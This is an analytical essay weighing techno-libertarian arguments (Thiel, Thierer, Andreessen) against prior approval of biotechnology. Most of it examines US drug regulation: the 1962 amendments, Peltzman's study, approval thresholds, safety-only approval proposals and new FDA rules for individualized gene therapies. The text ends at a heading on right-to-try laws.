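# The Techno-Libertarian Case Against Global Governance and State Oversight of Biotechnology

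## What techno-libertarians believe, and how biotechnology is overseen

Techno-libertarianism is the view that technology advances human freedom and welfare best when states and treaties restrain it least. It developed alongside the commercial internet in California in the 1990s, and its best-known adherents are technology investors and company founders, along with a few policy scholars. Most of their writing concerns software. Biotechnology, which uses living cells and genes to make medicines, crops and other products, is a harder case for them because most rich countries require prior approval for much of it, meaning that an authority must judge a product or experiment acceptable before it can go ahead. Techno-libertarians prefer the opposite default, permissionless innovation, under which people may try anything and society deals with harms afterwards. They are even more wary of global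 governance, meaning rules, bodies and enforcement that bind many or all countries, from treaties up to a world government.

Critics coined most of the names for this outlook. The political theorist Langdon Winner called it cyberlibertarianism. *Taking the Politics of Technology Seriously* (Vagle, 2025) quotes his definition, which joins "ecstatic enthusiasm for electronically mediated forms of living" to right-wing libertarian ideas about freedom and politics. Two English media theorists, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, called it the "Californian Ideology" in 1995. A Virginia Tech case study, *Silicon Valley Ideologies* (2025), divides the outlook into radical individualism, free-market philosophy and techno-utopianism.

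Van Wijk and Ferreira Gomes (2026), two researchers at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch foreign-policy think tank, give a longer list in *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*: growth, optimisation (treating social problems as engineering problems), automation, liberty from regulation and democratic constraint, and salvation (the promise that acceleration will bring abundance and even lift people past their biological limits). Biotechnology falls under salvation. These definitions come from opponents and reflect their views. Van Wijk and Ferreira Gomes write that techno-libertarians pursue growth regardless of social or environmental harm, a description hardly any techno-libertarian would accept. Techno-libertarians usually argue that growth pays for welfare and clean air.

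### Thiel, Thierer and Andreessen

Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook. *The Education of a Libertarian*, his 2009 essay for the Cato Institute's online magazine, Cato Unbound, is an early and much-quoted statement of the political side of techno-libertarianism. In it he wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible." He argued that capitalism is unpopular with voters, and that "capitalist democracy" had become a contradiction since 1920 because of the growing number of welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, two groups he thought hard for libertarians to win. The response to the 2008 financial crisis, he wrote, was more debt and more government. He concluded that trying to persuade the public was futile and that libertarians should use technology to escape politics, whether in cyberspace, in outer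 space or in floating settlements at sea.

Thiel's argument is weakest where it moves from "voters reject my programme" to "democracy and freedom conflict." That step works only if freedom means the low-tax, lightly regulated order that the voters turned down. Someone who counts public health insurance as a gain in freedom will see no conflict. After readers objected to the passage on women's votes, Thiel added that he did not want to disenfranchise anyone. He restated his complaint as the claim that politics means interfering with other people's lives without their consent, a version that applies better to medicine.

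Adam Thierer, a policy scholar then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, is concerned with who should carry the burden of proof and does not object to democracy. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), he argues that the default should be "innovation allowed", so that the creators of a new technology need not seek official approval before releasing it. He would require anyone who wants a restriction in advance to justify it with an analysis of costs and benefits. He contrasts this approach with the precautionary principle, which he describes as barring an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. His description fits the strong version of the principle, but there are milder ones. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, complain that some policymakers use the contrast to portray all precaution as Luddism. Thierer conceded part of this in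 the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), granting that precaution takes many forms and that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm.

He also makes exceptions, which matter more than the rule for biotechnology. Precaution may make sense, he writes, when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic; governments restrict uranium and bazookas for such reasons. He adds that genetic experimentation and human cloning raise questions about human nature and later generations that make the case for prudence "easier to make." His criteria conflict on the worst biological risk, an engineered pandemic. It would be physical, irreversible and catastrophic, which favors precaution. But it is also improbable in any given year and has no clear date, and he lists improbable and distant harms among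 those that do not generally justify precaution. He leaves such conflicts to cost-benefit analysis, which here would require a probability that nobody knows well.

The third text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), allows no exceptions. Marc Andreessen, a web browser pioneer who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote it as a creed, with many sentences beginning "We believe." He holds that everything good comes from growth, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that more technology can solve any material problem. He then lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. They include a six-decade "demoralization campaign" with slogans such as existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, trust and safety, and risk management. He also names central planning, bureaucracy, regulatory capture, cartels,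 the unaccountable expert, and the "Universal and Homogeneous State" of the philosopher Alexandre Kojève, who thought history would end in a single worldwide political order. He is harshest about the precautionary principle, which he calls "deeply immoral." He says its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, although historians usually trace it to West German clean-air policy of the 1970s.

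Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that the passage on lives lost to slow innovation would have been a powerful argument if he had stopped there. That seems right. The manifesto also treats risk management as an enemy, which is an odd position for anyone who wants new medicines, since every company that runs a drug trial has to manage risk.

Thiel has moved the other way. In an undated interview with the Hoover Institution, he said he was still in the "accelerationist camp" and favored deregulation. But he also said that much of science and technology has a violent, even apocalyptic side, and that fear of it partly explains why progress slowed. He gave the example of the mRNA vaccine, a breakthrough that he said people find hard to celebrate because it reminds them of gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new abilities. He wanted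 more progress in biotechnology but acknowledged that more progress might have brought dangers.

### Libertarians, nationalists and lobbyists

Ordinary libertarians think the state should leave people alone because liberty is their right, even if the results are mediocre. Techno-libertarians base their case much more on results. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, an insider's 2025 essay in American Affairs, goes so far as to reject the label, arguing that people in technology want to cut regulation when doing so speeds up progress and care little for liberty as an end in itself. If that is so, evidence can weaken their position in a way that it cannot weaken a belief in natural rights, and someone who claims that looser drug rules save lives has to show that they do.

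Nationalism differs from techno-libertarianism, although since 2025 the same people have often held both views. Van Wijk and Ferreira Gomes describe a fusion of the two in Donald Trump's second administration, which rolled back safeguards on AI and also set out to promote "American AI" abroad as an instrument of national power. The two conflict because a state that chooses an industry and sells its products is intervening in the market. Thiel's own views contain a similar conflict, since he told the Hoover Institution that he believes in free trade and opposes tariffs, except against China.

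A lobbyist wants whatever rule suits the client, even a stricter one if it burdens a rival more. A consistent techno-libertarian would oppose such a rule. In practice the two have become harder to tell apart because, as van Wijk and Ferreira Gomes point out, some technology executives and investors now work inside the American government, while others press it from outside. This raises the question of whether the techno-libertarian principle is just disguised self-interest.

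Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra provide the best evidence on this in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). In the last week of February 2017, they tried to reach 4,245 founders and chief executives drawn from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 responses (16%) and analysed only those from US citizens and residents, about 600 in total. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

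The entrepreneurs were not libertarians in the usual sense. Three quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% had supported Donald Trump. Universal healthcare had the backing of 82%, even if it meant higher taxes, and 83% backed higher taxes on incomes above a million dollars. They resembled Republican donors on regulation, as 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers and 70% opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company. The survey also asked people to choose among four combinations of views.

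| Should government tightly regulate business, and tax the wealthy to fund social programmes? | Technology entrepreneurs | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires among the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Redistribute only | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate only | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

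To test for self-interest, Broockman and colleagues asked half of each group whether Uber's higher fares at busy times were fair, and the other half whether florists may fairly raise prices on a holiday. Among the entrepreneurs, 93% approved of Uber's pricing and 96% approved of the florists', though they had no stake in florists' prices. Stanford computer science students, who were not yet in business, leaned the same way, with 57% choosing "redistribute only," compared with 39% of biology students. Self-interest surely plays a part, and the survey cannot rule out that the students had their future careers in mind, but a general liking for markets seems to explain some of these views.

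One result bears directly on medicine. On a four-point scale of agreement that government regulation "does more harm than good," the entrepreneurs averaged 2.61 when the question named business in general. When it named the pharmaceutical industry, their average fell by 0.37 points, to just below the midpoint. People who dislike regulation as a rule were, on balance, not hostile to regulating drug companies. (Some may have been thinking of prices and not of trials; the question did not separate the two.)

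"Techno-libertarian" is a fair name for a view about regulating technology and for the writers and investors who argue for it, but it describes the technology industry poorly. Only about a fifth of the founders surveyed rejected both tight regulation and redistribution, and fewer than a quarter agreed with a plain statement of libertarian philosophy. The survey is also old, and it offers little evidence about the handful of billionaires with the most political influence, many of whom moved towards Trump in 2024. American Affairs treats the 2017 answers as proof that the technology industry never fully belonged with the Democrats. That is plausible, but a single survey from before the move can't show what changed afterwards.

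### Five arguments for loosening control

The same five arguments turn up whether the subject is a cancer drug, an edited embryo or a treaty.

Cost of delay is the harm to people who would have benefited had a technology arrived sooner. If a treatment would save N lives a year and review delays it by D years, the delay leads to N × D deaths, and review is justified only if it prevents more deaths than that. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people a year if it works. Two years of extra testing would then lead to 2,000 deaths. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the drug would kill 30,000 people before doctors noticed, and the testing would reveal this, testing saves an expected 3,000 lives and is worth the wait. At one in a hundred, it saves an expected 300 and is not. *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, from the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, applies this argument to dying cancer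 patients who must wait for permission to try a drug. Andreessen applies it to AI, and calls deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder." The calculation assumes that the drug works, but most drugs that enter human trials fail. Patients who wait for an ineffective drug lose no medical benefit, and trials are how anyone finds out whether a drug works.

A second argument is about what regulators can know. Andreessen takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among buyers and sellers, so a central planner can never gather it. Thierer argues that people learn what a technology is good for, and how to live with it, by trying it and making mistakes. This reasoning is persuasive for ride-hailing, where a passenger knows at once whether the ride was good, but much less so for medicines. When a patient recovers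 after taking a pill, neither the patient nor the doctor can tell whether the pill was the cause. Finding out requires comparing large groups of treated and untreated people, so a market can't simply collect this knowledge from individual users.

Capture means that established companies come to steer the regulator that is supposed to oversee them. Strict rules then protect these companies, because they can afford paperwork that newcomers can't. Thierer adds that incumbents play on fears of new technology to defend older products, and quotes a congressman, Jim Cooper: "The future has no lobbyists." By 2026 Cooper's claim had become hard to defend, at least for software, because Trump had made David Sacks, a technology investor from the PayPal circle, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The capture argument therefore also applies to deregulation, since an industry could steer the office that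 repeals rules.

Techno-libertarians link consent with exit, holding that adults who understand a risk should be free to take it and that people who dislike a country's rules should be free to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit from "voice," the attempt to change an organisation from within. Neil Malhotra, who co-wrote the survey, used this distinction in Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* to ask whether technology elites would work inside the Democratic Party or abandon it. In his 2009 essay, Thiel argues for exit from politics altogether. Thierer describes a more everyday form, regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to the place with the most permissive rules. His biotechnology example is 23andMe, which sells genetic tests by post. American regulators ordered it in 2013 to stop marketing health information with its kits, while British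 regulators allowed the product, with cautions. Thierer thinks such competition between countries puts healthy pressure on governments.

Whether consent can justify a risk depends on who bears it. A patient can agree to take an experimental drug, but a child cannot agree to changes its parents had made to the embryo, and people in the next country cannot agree to a laboratory leak. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside an agreement an externality, and ordinary libertarian theory has always allowed the state to address externalities.

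The last argument is about concentrated power, and it applies most strongly to worldwide rules. If one country adopts a bad rule, people can see that its neighbours are doing better, and they can move. A rule that binds every country leaves them no better results to compare and nowhere to go. An authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere could also enforce other things, and no outside power would remain to resist it. Andreessen's hostility to Kojève's universal state fits this argument, as does Thiel's remark that there are "no truly free places left." Thiel has since put that worry in religious terms, casting world government as the Antichrist. Both men are less critical of private power. Thiel ended his essay by suggesting hopefully that the fate of the world might depend on "a single person" who builds the machinery of freedom, but anyone who doesn't trust that person would see the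 same danger of concentrated power.

### From laboratory to pharmacy

Medicines have the most developed system of prior approval in biotechnology. In the United States, a company begins with laboratory and animal tests, then must satisfy two separate bodies before it gives the drug to a person. Other rich countries follow much the same steps.

One is an ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board. It has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The members read the trial plan and check whether the risks are reasonable given the possible benefits to patients or science, whether the researchers are choosing participants fairly, and whether the consent form honestly explains what could happen to participants. They can refuse a trial, demand changes or stop one already under way.

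The other is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the national regulator. The company sends it the animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and the plan for the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the trial may begin, so at this stage the system is closer to Thierer's default than its reputation suggests.

Human testing usually runs in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and what dose people tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients with the disease and look for early signs that it works and for common side effects. Phase 3 enrols hundreds or thousands of patients, whom researchers normally assign at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Where they can, researchers keep patients and doctors from knowing who got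 which. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything but the drug, so a difference in outcomes too large to be explained by chance was probably caused by the drug. Even a phase 3 trial can miss rare harms, because a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000.

The company then applies for approval, and FDA staff review the data, the factory and the proposed label, typically for six to ten months. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency does the scientific assessment and the European Commission makes the decision. Getting a drug from the first volunteer to the pharmacy often takes most of a decade, and more of that time goes to trials than to regulatory review. Reformers concerned about the harm caused by delay could therefore save months by speeding up reviews, but to save years they would have to let patients have drugs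 on less evidence. Other rules cover modified crops, edited embryos and synthetic DNA, though some places have hardly any.

Outside the European Union, no international body has comparable powers. No worldwide body can approve a medicine for sale, stop a trial or close a laboratory on its own authority. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and they carry it out through their own laws, inspectors and courts. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 prohibits heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to descendants, but Britain and Germany never signed it. The World Health Organization can declare an emergency and advise governments, but it cannot compel them to follow its advice.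 How strictly an international rule on biotechnology is applied therefore depends on each government's willingness to enforce it, and a company that finds one country too strict can look for another.

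## Drug approval in the United States: does caution cost more lives than it saves?

The techno-libertarian case is strongest for drug approval, because adults who take a new medicine bear most of the risk themselves and can agree to it. Drug approval is also where economists have tried hardest to quantify the harm caused by delay.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Before 1938 an American company could sell a drug without testing it on anyone. In 1937 one firm dissolved sulfanilamide, a useful treatment for infections, in a chemical relative of antifreeze, checked the taste and colour, and put it on sale. About a hundred people died. Congress responded with a law requiring companies to show a drug was safe before selling it. But a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, and it did not have to show that the drug worked.

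The requirement to prove that drugs work grew out of a dispute over prices. FDA historian John Swann recounts the history in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug industry mark-ups in 1959, and a former drug executive remarked that some of the industry's products didn't work. Kefauver's 1961 bill met opposition from the industry, the American Medical Association and members of his own party. Then thalidomide made the news. A German company had introduced it as a sedative in 1956, doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a new FDA medical officer, had refused the American application because the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research. Kefauver's staff leaked her story to the Washington Post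 in July 1962, and Congress passed the bill unanimously that October.

The Kefauver-Harris amendments made companies prove effectiveness with "adequate and well-controlled" studies. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, they also ended automatic approval when the agency did not object, required informed consent from people in trials, and made the FDA review whether the drugs it had cleared since 1938 worked.

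Libertarians are right that thalidomide is an odd justification for the efficacy rule. Kelsey stopped the drug on safety grounds under the old law, and it worked well as a sedative. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who doubt that even the new rules would have caught the drug's defect, because laboratories seldom used the strain of rodent that would have revealed it. But the 1962 rules also covered trials and consent, and so dealt directly with the way the American manufacturer had distributed thalidomide. It had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for investigation, and they gave it to at least 15,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. About 10 of the 17 American cases came from this distribution.

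### Peltzman's missing drugs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious attempt to determine whether the amendments had done more good than harm. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, he estimated what consumers gained when ineffective drugs were kept off the market and compared it with what they lost when effective drugs never reached it.

To estimate the loss, he needed to know how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law. Developing a drug took about two years before 1962, so he predicted the number of new drugs each year from the size of the market two years earlier. The model fitted the 1950s well. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the agency from FDAReview.org, reports that the model forecast an average of 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Companies actually introduced 16 a year between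 1963 and 1970, down from 42 a year between 1951 and 1962.

Peltzman used sales data to estimate the amendments' benefit. If the old system had let in many useless drugs, doctors would have tried them, been disappointed and stopped prescribing them, so sales of older drugs should have fallen faster than sales of drugs that had passed the new test. He found little sign of this. He concluded that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

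Milton Friedman publicised the result in Newsweek. A notice in Reason (1973) admired the study's technique and predicted that the FDA would respond by disputing whether consumers can judge a drug's effectiveness, or by telling anecdotes. Reason considered the first response an evasion, but it is the strongest objection to the study. Peltzman assumed that doctors learn from experience which drugs fail. John Rasko, a physician at the University of Sydney, attacked the same assumption in Medical Xpress (2017), saying that the most extreme deregulators treat good sales as proof that a medicine works. The FDA's review of older drugs is also evidence against the assumption. By 1984 the agency had reviewed 3,443 products from before the amendments and judged 1,051 of them, three in ten, ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing many of those for years.

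In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of efficacy. This suggests that the law did real damage to innovation, but that something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, also reduced it in both countries.

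Counting drugs also doesn't show which ones were missing. Beta-blockers, which treat heart disease, reached American patients years after British ones. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year, and it is often cited as an example of deadly delay. Doctors in Britain, where practolol was already in use, then discovered that it could damage patients' eyes and abdominal tissue, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Wardell may have been right about the lives saved from heart attacks, but anyone who cites his estimate should also mention these harms.

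Casey Mulligan, another Chicago economist, returned to the subject in *Peltzman Revisited*. He argues that accelerated approval of the Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits because it protected health and revived the economy. He also identifies a harm from delay that Peltzman had left out: people waiting for an approved treatment turn to unproven ones outside the FDA's control. Both points seem sound, but the vaccines are a poor argument against efficacy trials because they went through very large ones (Pfizer's enrolled about 43,000 people). Governments saved time by paying for factories in advance and overlapping the trial phases.

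### Two kinds of error

A regulator can make a type I error (a false positive) by approving a drug that doesn't work, or a type II error by rejecting one that does. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the libertarian foundation FEE, argues that officials fear type I errors far more. Newspapers print the names of people killed by an approved drug, but those who die because a good drug arrives late form an "invisible graveyard", and even their families don't know that the FDA played a part.

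Jim O'Neill, a former health official who went on to work for Peter Thiel, described the same incentive. He said he was surprised to find that FDA staff liked approving drugs. But whenever someone falls ill from an approved product, he said in a 2014 speech quoted by Scientific American's *Trump Considers FDA Chief*, a congressional committee that controls the commissioner's budget makes the commissioner explain under oath why he took such a rash decision.

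This argument is convincing but incomplete, because the public does sometimes notice patients waiting for a drug. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters, and in 1992 the agency created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a laboratory measure that probably predicts a benefit. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, found in 2002 that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with more press coverage and richer patient groups. The bias towards caution is probably worst for diseases whose patients are few, poor or badly organised.

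The trade-off between approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones can be calculated. Suppose companies bring 1,000 candidates to a final trial and 100 of them work. By convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck (the one-sided false-positive rate), and an effective one has an 80% chance of passing (the trial's power). So 80 effective drugs get through, along with about 22 useless ones. If the regulator instead accepts a false-positive rate of 20% and the trial is otherwise unchanged, the pass mark falls from 1.96 standard errors above zero to 0.84. An effective drug scores 2.8 on average, so its margin over the pass mark grows from 0.84 to 1.96, and its chance of passing rises to about 97.5%.

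| False-positive rate | Power | Effective drugs approved, of 100 | Useless drugs approved, of 900 | Share of approved drugs that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 80% | 80 | about 22 | 78% |
| 20% | 97.5% | about 97 | 180 | 35% |

Relaxing the rule gives patients about 17 more good drugs and 158 more useless ones, or nine useless drugs for each good one. That might be worthwhile for someone with a fatal cancer and no other treatment, but it would seriously harm people with high blood pressure, because a useless pill would often replace one that works. The ratio is this high only because so few of the candidates were effective. If half of them had been, relaxing the rule would have let in one useless drug for each extra good one.

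### A different threshold for each disease

If the right balance depends on the disease, a single approval threshold for all diseases makes little sense. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what the threshold should be for 25 of the diseases that cause the most early death in the United States. An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the model in full.

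They measure harm in health, not money. Rejecting an effective drug costs each patient the severity of the disease, which they calculate as

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease).

Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They put the harm to each patient from the side effects of a useless approved drug at 0.07, whatever the drug, by applying the same formula to injuries from medical treatment in general. They also count harm during the trial to the volunteers who take a useless drug and to everyone who waits while the company enrols more patients. Then they find the trial size and pass mark that minimize the total expected harm.

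| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These figures come from the 2015 version. The published article gives 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

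In the study's model, the best rule is looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases, and FEE took the study as evidence that the FDA is far too conservative. But the other five diseases are chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer, which account for about three quarters of all the cases in the study. By the model's standard, then, the FDA is slightly too lax for most of these patients. The study also doesn't support skipping large trials. Even for pancreatic cancer, the best trial in the model has more than 2,000 volunteers, nearly as many as a conventional trial with 85% power would need.

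The 28% threshold for pancreatic cancer also assumes that half of the drugs in final trials work. If only one in ten worked, the same formula, with a trial of the same size, would give a threshold of about 8.5%. Half is a reasonable guess for phase 3 today, because earlier phases have eliminated many failures. The model treats that share as fixed, but it might fall under a 28% threshold, because a company that knew a useless drug had better than a one-in-four chance of approval would have good reason to put more drugs that were unlikely to work into trials.

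Still, the basic idea is hard to dispute, and the FDA already follows it informally when it accepts thinner evidence for desperate patients. UCLA Anderson Review describes a later model, by three UCLA researchers, for doing this systematically. The agency has been slower to change its statistical standards. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which formally combine prior knowledge with new results. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes with some disappointment that the first method the guidance proposes for designing such a trial is to calibrate it to the false-positive rate. A company that chooses this method must still meet much the same standard of evidence.

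### Approval on safety alone

O'Neill would go much further. In the same 2014 speech, at a conference on anti-ageing research, he proposed that the FDA approve drugs once companies have shown they are safe and let patients use them at their own risk. "Let's prove efficacy after they've been legalized," he said, according to Healio's *Potential FDA pick favors approving drugs before efficacy demonstrated* (2017). This would undo the central provision of the 1962 law. It would also apply to every drug and every buyer, whereas right-to-try laws give particular patients a route to unapproved treatments.

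Drug developers objected that safety means nothing by itself. A chemist with 27 years in drug discovery wrote in ACSH's *How Might a New FDA Head Improve Drug Approval?* that safety and efficacy can only be judged together. Many cancer drugs, for example, are poisons, and doctors give them only because trials have shown that the benefit can outweigh the damage. A contributor to Econlib (2017) granted this but made the good point that doctors already prescribe cancer drugs for uses in which nobody has proved efficacy to the FDA. The law allows such "off-label" prescribing for any approved drug, so a large part of American medicine already functions under what is more or less safety-only approval.

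In January 2017, when O'Neill was reportedly a candidate to run the agency, the FDA published a report on 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that looked promising in phase 2 trials but failed in phase 3. Two of the cases bear on how well off-label use works. Recombinant Factor VIIa helps people with haemophilia form clots, so it seemed a sensible treatment for bleeding in the brain. A skin patch that relieved nerve pain after shingles seemed likely to relieve nerve pain from HIV. FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) reports that neither proved effective for the new use.

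Of the 22 products, 14 failed on efficacy, one on safety and seven on both. The last eight count most against O'Neill's proposal, because they had seemed safe enough to enter phase 3. Torcetrapib, Pfizer's heart drug, raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol in phase 2. Pfizer then tested it against a placebo in more than 15,000 people, all of whom also took a statin. Patients on torcetrapib were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die, with 93 deaths against 59 in the placebo group. If a million similar patients had taken it for the same year and a half or so, about 4,500 more of them would have died. Those deaths could have gone unnoticed, as deaths from delayed approvals can, because a doctor who lost one patient to a heart attack would have had no reason to suspect the pill.

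The FDA chose these cases to make a point, and it says they are not an estimate of how often phase 2 results mislead. BioPharma Dive noted at the time that the report gave defenders of the existing rules an argument against O'Neill and the other rumoured candidates. The report cannot show that the system prevents more deaths than it causes, but it does show that researchers often can't "prove safety first, efficacy later", since the trial that revealed torcetrapib's danger was the one testing whether it worked.

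Some companies would still run such trials after approval, as O'Neill could reply, but a company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that might end its sales. Patients who can buy the drug also have little reason to accept a 50% chance of a placebo.

Carpenter objects in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, and in related essays that approval also supports the market for drugs by giving doctors and patients a reason to trust them. Neither can judge a new drug by trying it, so if companies could sell anything that was not poisonous, sensible buyers would be suspicious of all of it, and a company with a good drug would struggle to charge enough to pay for its trials. The approval requirement applies to every competitor, so a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on evidence does not lose out to one that spends the money on advertising.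 On this view, critics who multiply lives saved per year by years of delay overstate the loss, because they assume doctors would have prescribed an unproven drug as readily as an approved one.

Libertarians answer that private bodies could supply the trust. Insurers would refuse to pay for drugs without evidence, and hospitals or medical journals could certify the good ones. That might work in part, though today those bodies rely heavily on trials that companies run because the FDA demands them. Dietary supplements are the nearest thing to a test, because companies can sell them without proving that they work. Americans spend tens of billions of dollars a year on supplements, so trust has not collapsed as Carpenter's argument might suggest. But sellers have also produced very little good evidence about whether supplements work, which matters more for medicine.

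O'Neill did not get the FDA job in 2017. He became deputy health secretary in June 2025 and left in February 2026, and approval on safety alone did not become policy during that time. Only Congress could make that change, because the efficacy requirement is in the statute. In November 2026 a Senate committee called off a vote on his nomination to lead the National Science Foundation. The chairman, Bill Cassidy, was concerned that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science", according to SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026). The White House had just withdrawn Heidi Overton's nomination for FDA commissioner, according to Raw Story's *Trump nominee's vote scrapped by GOP leader* (2026).

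### Treatments for one patient

The FDA has meanwhile loosened its rules for treatments tailored to a single patient, where the case for doing so is strongest. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing therapy for the mutation that left a baby, KJ Muldoon, unable to clear ammonia from his blood. He improved after treatment. Nobody can run a randomised trial on one patient, and under the ordinary rules a version for another child's mutation would have counted as a new product.

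In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on its "plausible mechanism framework". Under this framework, a developer identifies the genetic fault that causes the disease, shows that the therapy corrects it, and compares the patient's progress with the known course of the illness. Pinchbeck (2026), in *Industry Insights*, judged that this gives developers more flexibility in how they use biological reasoning, biomarkers and records of untreated patients, without lowering the standard of evidence.

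The name is awkward because the agency's own 2017 report found that most of the 22 failures also had a plausible mechanism. But KJ's illness came from a single gene, whereas heart disease and Alzheimer's have many interacting causes. A therapy that repairs that gene is much more likely to work than one that adjusts cholesterol. It can still edit the wrong stretch of DNA, though, and a handful of patients is too few to reveal a rare harm.

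A second draft, the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), followed on 27 October. A gene editor has a part that cuts or rewrites DNA and a guide molecule that leads it to the right place. Under the draft, a company could describe a family of products in one application and then change the guide from patient to patient. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, reported that the plan is for treatments that help different groups of patients with the same disease. Beam Therapeutics, which makes such editors, expects each new version to need about 10% of the work of a full application, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026). No product had yet gone through the process.

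For larger groups of patients, the standard has depended a good deal on who is in charge. The company uniQure wanted approval for a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, based on an early trial and a comparison with patients outside it. The FDA said no, and strongly recommended a randomised trial in which some patients would have sham brain surgery. Vinay Prasad, who ran the division responsible, left in April 2026. Later stories in BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* collection report that shares in gene therapy companies rose on news of his exit, and that uniQure then decided to apply after all, a reversal that reflected "major shifts at FDA". This episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that the FDA always errs towards caution. It also leaves patients unsure whether the evidence improved or only the politics changed.

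The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, wants to reduce some of the regulatory uncertainty by law. Its January 2026 paper, *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, says that China's share of the world's drug development has risen from 6% to 30% in a decade, partly because American regulation is slow and unpredictable. The paper's 22 proposals include a single ethics review for trials at many hospitals and a rule that the FDA may hold up a phase 1 trial only over a credible safety concern. Some of the developers the commission consulted did not know that the FDA already has a 30-day limit on objections. Several other proposals would give the agency more and better-trained staff, a remedy for delay that techno-libertarians seldom mention.

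The commission also wants Congress to put the plausible mechanism route through formal rulemaking, in which the FDA must publish a proposal, answer public comments and follow the resulting rule. Guidance does not bind the FDA, and later officials can withdraw it.

Its fourth proposal is a "regulatory sandbox", a favourite term of technology investors. In finance this usually means letting start-ups sell new products under lighter rules. In the commission's tamer version, the FDA would try out new ways of reviewing emerging biotechnology products for a limited time, then adopt the successful ones across the agency. Companies would still need FDA approval before they could sell anything.

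## Right-to-try laws and Montana's experimental treatment centres

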